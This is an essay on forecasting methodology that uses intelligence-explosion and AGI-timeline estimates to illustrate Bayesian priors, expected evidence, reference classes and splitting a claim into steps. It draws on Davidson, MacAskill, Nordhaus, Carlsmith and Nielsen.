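Some of Popper's followers think it is a mistake to put any probability on future technology. Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, argued for this in *Probabilities Without Measurements*, one of a series of letters he exchanged with Mauricio, who studies political science, economics and philosophy. Masrani relied on an argument from Popper's book *The Poverty of Historicism*:

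1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge, because anyone who knew tomorrow's discoveries would have made them today.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Masrani allowed conditional predictions, such as "if Y happens, X will happen". He thought the argument ruled out unconditional ones, including those that give only a probability, because nobody can assign probabilities to events they can't yet conceive of. He was mainly arguing against the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI.

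Mauricio replied in *Human Decision Making* that an argument against definite predictions doesn't rule out probabilities, because people who can't say how the future will go still aren't completely clueless about it. Masrani then narrowed his claim, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, to forecasts that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. Halley's comet will return whatever anyone learns in the meantime, but Malthus's forecast of mass starvation depended on later discoveries, as does any forecast about superintelligent AI. Masrani argued that new knowledge can change such estimates completely, as in Ord's example of an elevator with a frayed cable, which is a risk until someone inspects the cable and finds that it is fine.

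The elevator is a better example for Mauricio. Before the inspection, a sensible person takes the stairs. She knows that her estimate may drop to zero within the hour, but it is the right one to act on now. Popper's second step is also weaker than Masrani needs it to be. Nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance, but people can often tell that one is likely. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, nobody knew the sequence of the human genome, but the project's planners had good reason to expect most of it within fifteen years, and they had it in 2003. The objection is stronger when a forecast depends on the content of a discovery. For example, whether improvements to AI will become harder to find depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.

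Masrani also complained that these probabilities don't come from measurements. Ord drew on expert views for his starting estimate, a roughly even chance that AI would outperform people at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagined another expert answering that the chance is 0.00001%, and pointed out that nobody would learn anything from the exchange. Mauricio cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose best forecasters did clearly better than chance on political events with no close precedent. Masrani answered that we can learn about a forecaster's feeling of certainty from a good record, but nothing about the future itself, and that a pub quiz would measure that feeling just as well. A few days later Mauricio added a correction that hurt his case more than Masrani's reply had. Tetlock had reported that the accuracy of experts fell toward chance about five years out.

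That correction is a reason to distrust anyone's precise number for 2050. From his first letter, Mauricio responded to this kind of uncertainty by keeping the numbers but using wide ranges. Masrani preferred to drop the numbers and criticize the arguments. The two methods differ less in practice than they seem to. Masrani wrote that he supports work on the risks of unaligned AI because Yudkowsky and others had successfully criticized his first choice, which was to do nothing. Arguments about an unprecedented event had changed his mind, and a credence is a way to record how much. In *Closing thoughts (Vaden)*, he found that he and Mauricio agreed on much more than they disputed, although he still objected that people take made-up numbers seriously once someone calls them "subjective probabilities".

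A numerical estimate on its own is nearly useless to anyone but the person who made it. It becomes more useful when that person also says which observations would change it and by how much, because those answers have to be consistent.

### Today's credence is an average of later ones

Take again the person with a 5% credence in an intelligence explosion. In 23 of her 100 possible worlds she finds the evidence and moves to 4/23, and in the other 77 she drops to 1/77. If she weights each result by its chance of happening, she gets

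23/100 × 4/23 + 77/100 × 1/77 = 4/100 + 1/100 = 5%

which is the credence she started with. Looking for evidence sorts the worlds into two groups, and sorting them can't change how many contain an explosion. For any claim H and evidence E,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

where "H given E" means the claim after the person has seen the evidence. Yudkowsky named this rule conservation of expected evidence. A person's credence today must equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

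The rule limits how often strong evidence can turn up. Suppose she is at 10% and thinks a certain result would take her to 50%. If the chance of that result is p, then p × 50% can't exceed 10%, because the other term in the sum can't be negative. So p is at most 20%, and it reaches 20% only if not seeing the result would take her to zero. If not seeing it would leave her at 5%, p is about 11%.

The chance that a credence will ever grow to x times its present size is at most 1 in x, so we can check a low credence without waiting for the outcome. Suppose someone puts an intelligence explosion at 1% but admits that she would go to 20% if an AI system completed a major research project without help. She can give that event at most a 5% chance. If she thinks it is as likely as not, her credence should already be at least 10%. The same limit applies to confident believers. Someone at 99% should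 give herself at most a 2% chance of ever dropping to 50%.

Frequent swings are suspicious too. A credence of 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of reaching 30%, and a credence of 30% has at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. The chance of rising from 20% to 30% and falling back ten times is therefore below half a percent. Someone whose credence rises with every product launch and falls again the next week is probably responding to whichever argument she heard last.

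### Updates that people can foresee

The rule constrains only the average change in credence, so a person can still expect her credence to move in a particular direction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing in 2023 about the risk of an AI catastrophe, gave the example of a person who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She should be 99% sure that her credence is about to rise. She can't raise it in advance, because the 99% chance of gaining one percentage point balances the 1% chance of losing 99.

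Carlsmith concluded that people should usually expect to move toward whatever they now think is true. Someone who considers a catastrophe unlikely should expect to worry less as she sees more evidence, so if she keeps getting more worried, something may be wrong with her estimate. But he described an exception, which he credited to the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so they begin with an 8% chance of dying. Most likely they will see no sign, and their chance of dying will rise to 10%. The passengers can foresee this likely increase, even though they will probably survive.

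Someone might think that AI systems will probably automate AI research but probably won't speed it up dramatically. If she gives automation by 2050 a 70% chance, and an intelligence explosion a 20% chance if automation happens and none otherwise, her credence in an explosion is 14%. She should expect that credence to rise toward 20% as automation advances. If automation goes as she predicted but her credence rises to 60%, either she has learned something else or the 20% was never her real opinion.

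Carlsmith noticed that he had made this kind of mistake. In 2021 he published a 5% estimate for a catastrophe by 2070, along with a 65% chance that people would have built the relevant AI systems by then. Dividing the first number by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems are built. He realized that he would be far more frightened than that if he faced such machines, and he soon more than doubled the 5% estimate. He blamed his gut feelings, because the machines had not felt real to him until he used some of the early ones, although he had expected them in the abstract.

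Imagined fear isn't always a good guide. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on the plane, so she shouldn't raise her estimate beforehand to match. Carlsmith trusts his later self more on AI because that person will have seen more. He also warned against keeping an old estimate for the sake of consistency. Someone who finds that her earlier estimate was badly wrong should correct it at once, even if the old estimate implied that she was very unlikely to reach her current one. The rule describes a reasoner who has already thought through every argument, which real people have not done.

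### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

To use such evidence, someone has to derive observations from the claim and check them. Nordhaus (2015) did this for economic growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He used "singularity" to mean a boundary beyond which advances in computing and AI make the economy grow faster and faster. This is broader than an intelligence explosion because it doesn't require AI systems to improve AI.

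The results of Hanson's model depend on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is above 1, a fall in the price of computing makes firms buy so much more of it that its share of total costs rises. When the elasticity is below 1, that share shrinks, and the work that computers can't do comes to dominate the economy. In a typical run, described in his post *Failed Singularity Model*, the labor force stays constant, technical change makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity between labor and information capital is 1.25. Growth then accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant, because the economy relies more and more on the input that is improving.

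The acceleration takes a long time to arrive. In the standard formula, the ratio of capital's income to labor's income rises with effective capital per worker raised to the power (1.25 − 1)/1.25, which is 0.2. Technical change of 10% a year therefore raises the ratio by only about 2% a year. At that rate the ratio doubles in about 35 years, or sooner if firms also invest heavily. An economy on this path should show signs of it decades before growth becomes extremely fast, and Nordhaus looked for those signs in US data.

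| What an approaching singularity should bring | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Consumers shift their spending from ordinary goods to information goods | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it was slowing |
| Investment goods become cheaper relative to wages, at an increasing rate | No |
| The stock of capital rises rapidly relative to output | No |
| Wage growth speeds up | No |
| Capital's share of national income heads toward 100% | Rising, but slowly |
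| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Rising, but slowly |

Hanson counted six predictions and reported that the data contradicted four. Futurism counted seven and reported that two were met. The totals agree if Hanson left out the test of consumer spending, which concerns what people buy rather than how firms produce it. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* called the rise in capital's share modest. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, took to mean not before 2100.

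The tests are good evidence against the slow process in Nordhaus's model but much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion. Suppose someone gives the slow process a 10% chance of being under way, and thinks the tests would come out positive 60% of the time if it is and 5% of the time if it isn't. The negative result then lowers her credence to about 4.5%. Now suppose she gives the same 10% chance to the claim that AI systems will take over AI research in the 2030s and speed it up within a few years. National statistics from the 2010s would look the same whether or not this happens, so a positive result has a 5% chance either way, and the negative one leaves her at 10%. Extending the slow rise in capital's share to 2100 doesn't help, because it assumes that the rate of change stays the same, which is the point in dispute.

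Nordhaus published the journal version in 2021, before large language models became widespread. Since then, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity growth has risen from about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 to around 2%. That is close to the average since 1947, so growth has recovered from a slow period but is not yet unusual. The productivity test still fails by Nordhaus's standard. It would become a strong test if AI systems had been doing most research and office work for several years and productivity growth remained ordinary.

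### Von Foerster's doomsday

Nordhaus derived several signs from a model and checked whether they had appeared. In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) instead fitted a curve to past population data. According to the curve, the human population would become infinite on the date in the title. *Time* reported that von Foerster, unlike a mystic, warned of extinction with "earnest and scholarly equations".

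The idea behind the curve is that people who can communicate share their inventions, so a larger population is better at overcoming the limits on its own growth. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population N:

dN/dt = aN²

With exponential growth, a population doubles at regular intervals. Here each doubling takes half as long as the one before, because the percentage growth rate doubles whenever the population does. Dividing both sides of the equation by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that von Foerster and his co-authors fitted a slightly more general equation, with two parameters, to 24 estimates of world population from the year 0 to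 1958. The best fit was very close to the simple version and put the infinity at 2026.87. The decimal corresponds to November 13, which was also von Foerster's birthday.

The curve fit the data well, and its forecasts were accurate for a while. Multiplying the population on the curve by the number of years left until the end of 2026 always gives about 180 billion. For 1994, with 33 years left, the curve gives about 5.5 billion people, and Willms notes that the real population was slightly higher. For 2020 it gives about 26 billion, but the real population was less than 8 billion. In October 2026, a month before the predicted date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) observed in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the world population "remains finite".

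The curve had only two parameters for 24 data points, so it wasn't overfitted. The fit was still weak evidence because it couldn't distinguish between the futures that mattered. The old pattern might continue until something catastrophic stopped it, or it might have held until 1958 and be about to end peacefully. Both hypotheses predict the same population for every year in the data, so their likelihood ratio is 1, however closely the curve fits. The fit did count against steady exponential growth over those two thousand years, but that is a claim about the past. Because people take up space, anyone could also have ruled out an infinite population beforehand.

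The success in 1994 was also misleading because the theory was about the growth rate, which no longer fit the curve. On the curve, the growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the number of years left, which for 1994 is 3%. The real rate was about 1.5% and had been falling since the late 1960s. The total still matched the curve only because the population had grown faster than the curve in the 1960s and slower later. Someone who checked only the total would have thought the theory was doing well when it had already failed. It is better to test the mechanism where possible, because a total can stay close to a prediction for decades after the mechanism has stopped working.

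In the population loop, more people produced more inventions, inventions produced more food and wealth, and wealth supported more people. The last link broke when parents chose to have fewer children as families became richer and more children survived. The proposed software loop does not depend on parents' choices. Better AI systems would supply more research labor, which would produce better systems, and a company can add research labor by running more copies of a program, as far as its computers allow. Parents were about equally likely to choose smaller families whether or not the software loop will work, so the failure of von Foerster's date barely changes the odds that it will.

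The case gives a reason to distrust fitted curves, since no one could have told from population data up to 1958 which link was about to break. A software loop could also break at some link, for instance if computing power runs short. Some people are more hopeful and argue that the old acceleration stopped because the supply of inventive people stopped accelerating, so machines that invent could restart it. That argument makes a software loop more plausible but doesn't measure one. Li and colleagues, who study an equation of the same family with software in place of people, say that recent signs of AI systems helping with research do not establish that an explosive loop exists.

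## Choosing a starting probability

A person can use Bayes's rule to calculate how much new evidence should change a probability, but she needs a starting probability first. If she based it on how often intelligence explosions have happened in the past, she would start at zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace faced a similar problem with the sunrise. Someone who has seen the sun rise on three days out of three shouldn't be certain that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the chance of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 4/5 after three days. You get the same answer if you add two imaginary observations, one sunrise and one failure, and take the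 share that are sunrises.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. Most people date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so he counted each year since then as one failed attempt. After n failures, Laplace's rule gives the next year a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. The chance that the next m years all fail is

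(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

because everything in between cancels. The chance of at least one success is therefore m/(n + m + 1). If no system yet meets Davidson's definition, n is 70 in 2026, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

But the rule starts with absurdly high probabilities. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last. The chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99% if each attempt lasts a month, and falls to 83% if each lasts two years. Laplace's starting assumption amounts to a strong opinion that ambitious projects succeed almost at once, even though it looks like pure ignorance.

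### Davidson's correction

Davidson kept one imaginary success but allowed any number of imaginary failures, b. The first year's chance of success becomes 1/(1 + b), and the formula becomes

chance of success in the next m years = m/(n + m + b)

Laplace's rule is the case where b is 1. At the start, when n is 0, the chance of success within b years is b/(b + b), or 50%. Davidson's preferred value was 299, so a well-informed person in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within about three centuries. With that value, the chance for the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

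The formula also shows how much the failures so far should count. With b at 1, seventy failed years cut the next year's chance from 1/2 to 1/72. With b at 299, they cut it only from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from seventy years without success. The record rules out high estimates for the next decade, since the formula can't give more than 10/80, or 12.5%, however small b is. But seventy years of failure can't by themselves justify an estimate below 1%. That would require b to be above 920, which means thinking that AGI already looked more than nine centuries away in 1956.

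Everything now depends on b. Davidson chose it by asking what four classes of past cases suggest about the first year's chance.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300 on a cautious reading or 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
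| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, he listed eleven achievements that took a median of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he preferred a cautious estimate, a 25% chance that a field reaches its goal within a century. The third class is a check on optimism, because if the same method gave every ambitious project of 2020 a good chance, it would predict more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects. The conjectures provide the best data but have the least to do with building AGI.

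Davidson chose a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and thought that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. His range still depends on the choice of reference classes, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed, but he reports what each class implies, so a reader who rejects one can recalculate.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains Davidson's model, called the model useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. Indeed, nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested how much this matters with a second model, in which researchers must complete several steps in order, each of unknown difficulty, so success is almost impossible in the early years. But when he gave both models the same chance of success within the first century, their yearly chances differed by at most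 a factor of about two after fifty years. The fictional first trial therefore has little effect on the estimate by 2026. A bigger weakness is that both models leave out information about how many steps remain, which is what most people arguing about AGI disagree about.

### Counting researchers and computing power

Counting each calendar year as one attempt gives a year in which a few dozen people worked on AI the same weight as a year in which tens of thousands did. Davidson therefore tried defining an attempt as a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers had put into AI. He used percentages because each advance in a technology tends to take more work than the last.

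The number of published AI papers had grown by about 11% a year over two decades, while the American research workforce had grown by 4.3% a year since 1930. On this measure, one year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The past seventy years then count as about 175 attempts and the next ten as about 25. The chance of AGI in the next decade is therefore 25/(175 + 25 + 299), or 5%, about twice the estimate from counting calendar years.

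Davidson also counted as an attempt each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop a single system. This gives the highest estimates, because computing was getting cheaper while developers were spending more on it, so many attempts fall within a few years. The result depends on a forecast of spending, and he assumed that the largest training run by 2036 would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. The lower figure is already out of date, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

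His central estimates of the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 were 4% using calendar years, 8% using researchers and 15% using computing power. He then averaged over all three, assigning a 10% chance that AGI is impossible and giving less weight to versions that had made AGI likely before 2020. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. When he assumed that AGI would still not have arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell to 4.6%.

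Davidson deliberately set these numbers without considering what AI systems can do. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards received only yearly reports on the number of researchers, the computing power they used and whether AGI existed. Someone who has also seen what the systems can do should update from these numbers. But if she has already used the growth of computing power to set her prior, she shouldn't count it again as evidence.

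Davidson's estimate is also for AGI, not an intelligence explosion. AGI could arrive without progress speeding up much, and an explosion doesn't require AGI, so his estimate is neither a forecast of an explosion nor an upper limit on its probability.

Davidson considered whether his method would give too much credit to wild ideas, such as finding the philosopher's stone. He answered that the inputs would differ, because people began looking for the stone much earlier, no serious research field is looking for it now, and there is no evidence that it can exist, whereas human beings show that general intelligence can. An intelligence explosion falls between these two cases. A serious field is working on automating AI research, but no existing case shows that the process would accelerate once automated. Someone adapting Davidson's method to an explosion should therefore put more than his 10%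 on the possibility that it can't happen.

### Would it make our time too special?

Another way to set a prior is to treat oneself as a random member of some group. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* applied this to the people who are interested in when AGI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of them live within the last doubling, so a random member should expect AGI soon. Similar reasoning about everyone who will ever live gives almost the opposite result.

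The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, restated this as the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. He measured influence by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them. An intelligence explosion is one of the main reasons people give for believing the claim. MacAskill attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky the view that a machine that improves itself within days or weeks could determine the course of the rest of history.

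MacAskill began with the self-sampling assumption, under which a person should set her prior as if she were drawn at random from everyone who ever lives. For example, a random person in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the country's 100 funniest people. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, the chance could be 1 in a million trillion. Raising the probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. A randomized trial that just passes the usual test of statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3. MacAskill doubted that informal arguments about future technology could be millions of times stronger than such a trial.

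Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objected that MacAskill had assumed a long future instead of treating it as uncertain. Parfit thought the present was decisive partly because humanity might not survive it. If N is the number of present and future people, in millions, the prior probability of being among the million most influential should be the average of 1/N over all possible futures. Short futures contribute most to that average. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the prior is at least 10% × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's lowest figure.

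Mogensen is right about the mathematics, but his correction helps the case for an intelligence explosion less than its size suggests. Raising the probability from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 would still take evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 8,000. In addition, the whole increase comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out, so it doesn't help someone who expects an explosion followed by a very long future.

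MacAskill reports in a note that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed starting from a Jeffreys prior, a relative of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure. After n centuries without the event, the next century has a chance of 1/(2n + 2). Counting the hundred or so centuries since farming began gives about 1 in 200, and counting the roughly 3,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* gives about 1 in 6,000. MacAskill objected that the result depends heavily on the reference class, and that the method would have predicted that the most influential people lived long ago. The first objection is fair, although both answers are thousands of times higher than 1 in 100 million. Davidson found the second fault in Laplace's rule too, and a lower chance for the first trial would fix it in both cases.

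The tiny prior also leaves out well-known facts about the present, and MacAskill accepts that two of them matter. Humanity still lives on one planet, so anyone's resources are a large share of the total, and the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. Even 2% annual growth would, after 10,000 years, produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so fast growth must be a brief phase. MacAskill writes that someone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in such a phase should give at least a 10% chance that it falls within the present 10,000 years.

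That is a large increase from 1 in 100 million, and it requires no evidence about AI. The remaining question is which century it will be. If the hundred centuries in those 10,000 years are equally likely, this one has a probability of 0.1%, and reaching 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 110 instead of ten million. MacAskill still thinks the evidence doesn't single out our century, and he may be right, but the evidence needed to do so is now of ordinary strength.

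MacAskill's second argument was that people gain influence as they learn more, so later generations should have more influence than we do. Mogensen pointed out that this makes people alive today the most influential of the at least 100 billion who have lived so far, which is the kind of claim that MacAskill's sampling rule makes improbable.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had long shared the suspicion behind MacAskill's first argument. In *All possible views about humanity's future are wild* (2021), he wrote that the "wildness" of living at such a special time was probably his biggest reason for doubting the case for transformative AI this century. He changed his mind after looking at the alternatives. Even if humanity took 100,000 years to build a civilization spanning the galaxy, he said in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, people alive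 today would still be among the earliest intelligent life in it. 80,000 Hours, the careers organization that published the interview, asked whether any option would make the present unremarkable and answered "not really". It acknowledged that we might be living in a computer simulation, but considered that possibility hardly less strange.

Karnofsky's argument shows that we can't reject a claim just because it would make our time special, since the slow view makes our time special too. But it doesn't favor the fast view over the slow one. Anyone who holds the fast view still has to explain why this century, out of the thousand in 100,000 years, should be the decisive one. If humanity instead stays small or dies out, far fewer people will ever live, so the sampling penalty is smaller.

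### Extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is true in terms of odds if an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior probability and extraordinary evidence is evidence that would be very improbable if the claim were false. Evidence brings a claim to an even chance when its likelihood ratio equals the prior odds against the claim. A claim at 2.6% therefore needs a ratio of 37, and a claim at 1 in 100 million needs a ratio of 100 million.

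People misuse the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence when they take "extraordinary" evidence to mean strange or dramatic evidence, since very strong evidence can be dull. MacAskill gives the example of a shuffled pack of cards dealt face up in a row. Any particular order has a prior probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet one look is enough to establish it, because someone looking at a different order would almost never mistake it for this one. A glance at a history book likewise establishes that we live early in the age of computers, even if few of the people who ever live will do so. Neither observation needs a clinical trial, so MacAskill's comparison with one is a weaker objection than it seems.

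Modest pieces of evidence can also combine into strong evidence. Ten findings that each have a likelihood ratio of 4 have a combined ratio of more than a million, provided they are independent. But ten essays that repeat Good's argument about machines designing better machines provide little more evidence than one, since a flaw in the argument would affect them all.

### Why surprising reports often point to error

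If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, a sensible observer concludes that nobody shuffled it. A shuffle is as likely to produce that order as any other, but another explanation for it is much more probable. MacAskill calls claims like the claim that this pack was shuffled "fishy", and thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is also fishy.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through the mathematics of such cases in his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). His example was Samuel Soal's telepathy experiments, in which a subject, Gloria Stewart, tried to guess which of five cards another person was looking at. She was right 9,410 times in 37,100 guesses, when luck alone would have given about 7,420. The probability of doing that well by luck is around 1 in 10¹³⁹. If luck and telepathy were the only possibilities, anyone who gave telepathy even a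 tiny prior probability would have to become nearly certain of it.

Jaynes did not, because error and fraud would explain the result just as well. Suppose a reader starts with a 1 in 1,000 credence that something was wrong with the experiment and a 1 in a million credence that Stewart was telepathic. The data eliminate luck. The other two explanations predicted the data equally well, so they keep their original ratio of 1,000 to 1. The reader ends up about 99.9% sure that something was wrong. Her credence in telepathy rises a thousandfold, to 0.1%, but another million guesses under the same conditions wouldn't raise it further, because error and fraud would explain those equally well. In 1978 the researcher Betty Markwick showed that Soal had manipulated the data in his experiments with another subject.

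MacAskill applies the same reasoning to his own thinking. If a chain of argument leads him to conclude that he lives at the most important time ever, he thinks a mistake in the argument is more likely than the conclusion. People notice what is happening around them more than what happened long ago. In the third century BC, the minister Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin conquered them, but its dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

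How much a believer in an intelligence explosion should worry that the claim seems fishy depends on her prior. Suppose a convincing case for an explosion would certainly appear if one were coming, and would have a 30% chance of appearing even if one weren't, because clever people can make a convincing case for many false things. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Someone who starts at 1 in 100 million moves to about 1 in 30 million and should assume that the argument contains a mistake, while someone who starts at 5% moves to about 15% and should take the argument seriously.

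The limit on the likelihood ratio applies to both of them, however. If false claims attract equally convincing cases 30% of the time, making the case more convincing can't raise the ratio above 3.3. Exceeding that limit takes evidence that mistaken reasoning would rarely produce, such as a measurement by someone who expected the opposite result. Likewise, if a company announced that its AI systems had done ten years of research in a month, readers should think an explosion more likely, but also a faulty measurement or an exaggeration by a company that stood to profit. An outside team could separate these explanations by using a different test, but not by repeating the company's own.

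### Which conclusions survive a change of prior

A conclusion is safer if people reach it from different starting points. The first four rows below use Davidson's formula for AGI within the next ten years, counting each calendar year as one attempt. The last row uses MacAskill's 1 in 100 million, although he gave it for a different claim. The two right-hand columns show the effect of adding evidence that is 10 or 100 times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't.

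| Starting point | Before other evidence | After a likelihood ratio of 10 | After a likelihood ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 12% | 58% | 93% |
| First-year chance of 1/100 | 5.6% | 37% | 86% |
| First-year chance of 1/300 | 2.6% | 21% | 73% |
| First-year chance of 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 9% | 48% |
| MacAskill's figure | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

Across the range that Davidson favored, from 1/1,000 to 1/100, AGI within a decade starts out unlikely but not negligible. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 makes it too probable to ignore from any of those starting points, but not more likely than not. A ratio of 100 brings even the lowest starting point close to an even chance. So fairly weak evidence is enough to make AGI within a decade worth preparing for anywhere in this range, but calling it probable takes strong evidence or a high starting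 point.

Neither conclusion holds in the last row. But that row applies only to someone who ignores how early in history she lives. Once she takes that into account, she may still think an intelligence explosion this century is very unlikely, but she needs a reason related to AI.

The likelihood ratios are the same in every row, so two people with very different priors can agree on how strong a piece of evidence is. If someone reports the ratio separately from her final credence, others can apply it to their own priors.

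The table is less helpful for the intelligence explosion itself. The seventy years since Dartmouth count as failed attempts to build AGI but not to start an explosion, because machines didn't do most of the AI research in any of those years. With no trials to count, we have to find another way to estimate the chance that progress would accelerate once machines did most of the research.

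## Splitting the claim into steps

When there are no past trials to count, a forecaster can split a claim into steps and judge each one separately. Some steps may resemble things people already know about, even if the whole claim doesn't.

### Nielsen's three steps

In January 2011 Nielsen tried this on Vinge's version of the singularity. He considered three events. People build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. Those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people. The world then changes so much that humans are no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth. As he defined them, each event can happen only if the one before it does, so

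P(transformed world) = P(human-level AI) × P(self-improvement given human-level AI) × P(transformed world given self-improvement)

Nielsen didn't defend a particular value for any step. He asked what range of values a reasonable person could hold.

| Step | Widest range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 100 years | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| Rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
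| Transformed world, given self-improvement | 20% to 90% | 30% to 80% |
| All three | 0.2% to 73% | 1% to 51% |

Nielsen kept the ranges away from 0 and 100% because people tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He thought that giving human-level AI a 1% chance meant claiming an insight into human thought that nobody yet had. He also thought that giving it a 99% chance meant claiming to know that no hidden obstacle existed, and ignoring a chance of at least a few percent that civilization would suffer a major setback within the century.

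Even the lowest answer, 1 in 500, is too high to ignore, and it requires extreme pessimism about all three steps. Multiplying the midpoints of the ranges gives 50% × 50% × 55%, or about 14%. Nielsen concluded that anyone who dismisses the singularity needs a carefully argued reason why it won't happen.

His last step concerns the consequences of an intelligence explosion, so someone estimating only the chance of the explosion can leave that step out. The widest range is then 1% to 81%, and the moderate range is 4% to 64%.

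### What an extra step does to the answer

An anonymous reader objected in the comments that Nielsen seemed to give every debatable step about the same range, so his answer depended on how many steps he happened to list. The reader suggested adding a step in which superintelligent machines take an interest in the world, instead of withdrawing into virtual worlds of their own, before they transform it. If this step and the one after it each get 20–90%, the range for Nielsen's original last step changes from 20–90% to 4–81%. The range for the whole chain falls to 0.04–66%, without any new evidence about machines.

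Nielsen replied that nothing changes, because the probability of the original step is by definition the product of the probabilities of its two parts. That is correct, but the complaint was about how people choose the numbers. Someone who gives the whole step 20–90% has to give its parts higher probabilities. The table shows what happens to a claim that deserves a probability of 10% to 90% when a forecaster splits it into equal steps.

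| Number of steps | Answer if every step gets 10–90% | Range each step needs to keep the answer at 10–90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% to 90% | 10% to 90% |
| 2 | 1% to 81% | 32% to 95% |
| 3 | 0.1% to 73% | 46% to 97% |
| 5 | 0.001% to 59% | 63% to 98% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion to 35% | 79% to 99% |

The reader then wrote out a chain of eight steps and argued that a skeptic could give nearly all of them a low probability. Nielsen looked at the middle steps, from someone inventing suitable software to a machine running long enough to become intelligent. Multiplied together, the reader's figures for these steps implied that if people invented a working design for AI, there was a 99% chance they would never get it to work. Nielsen thought no reasonable person would believe that, so some of the figures had to be too low.

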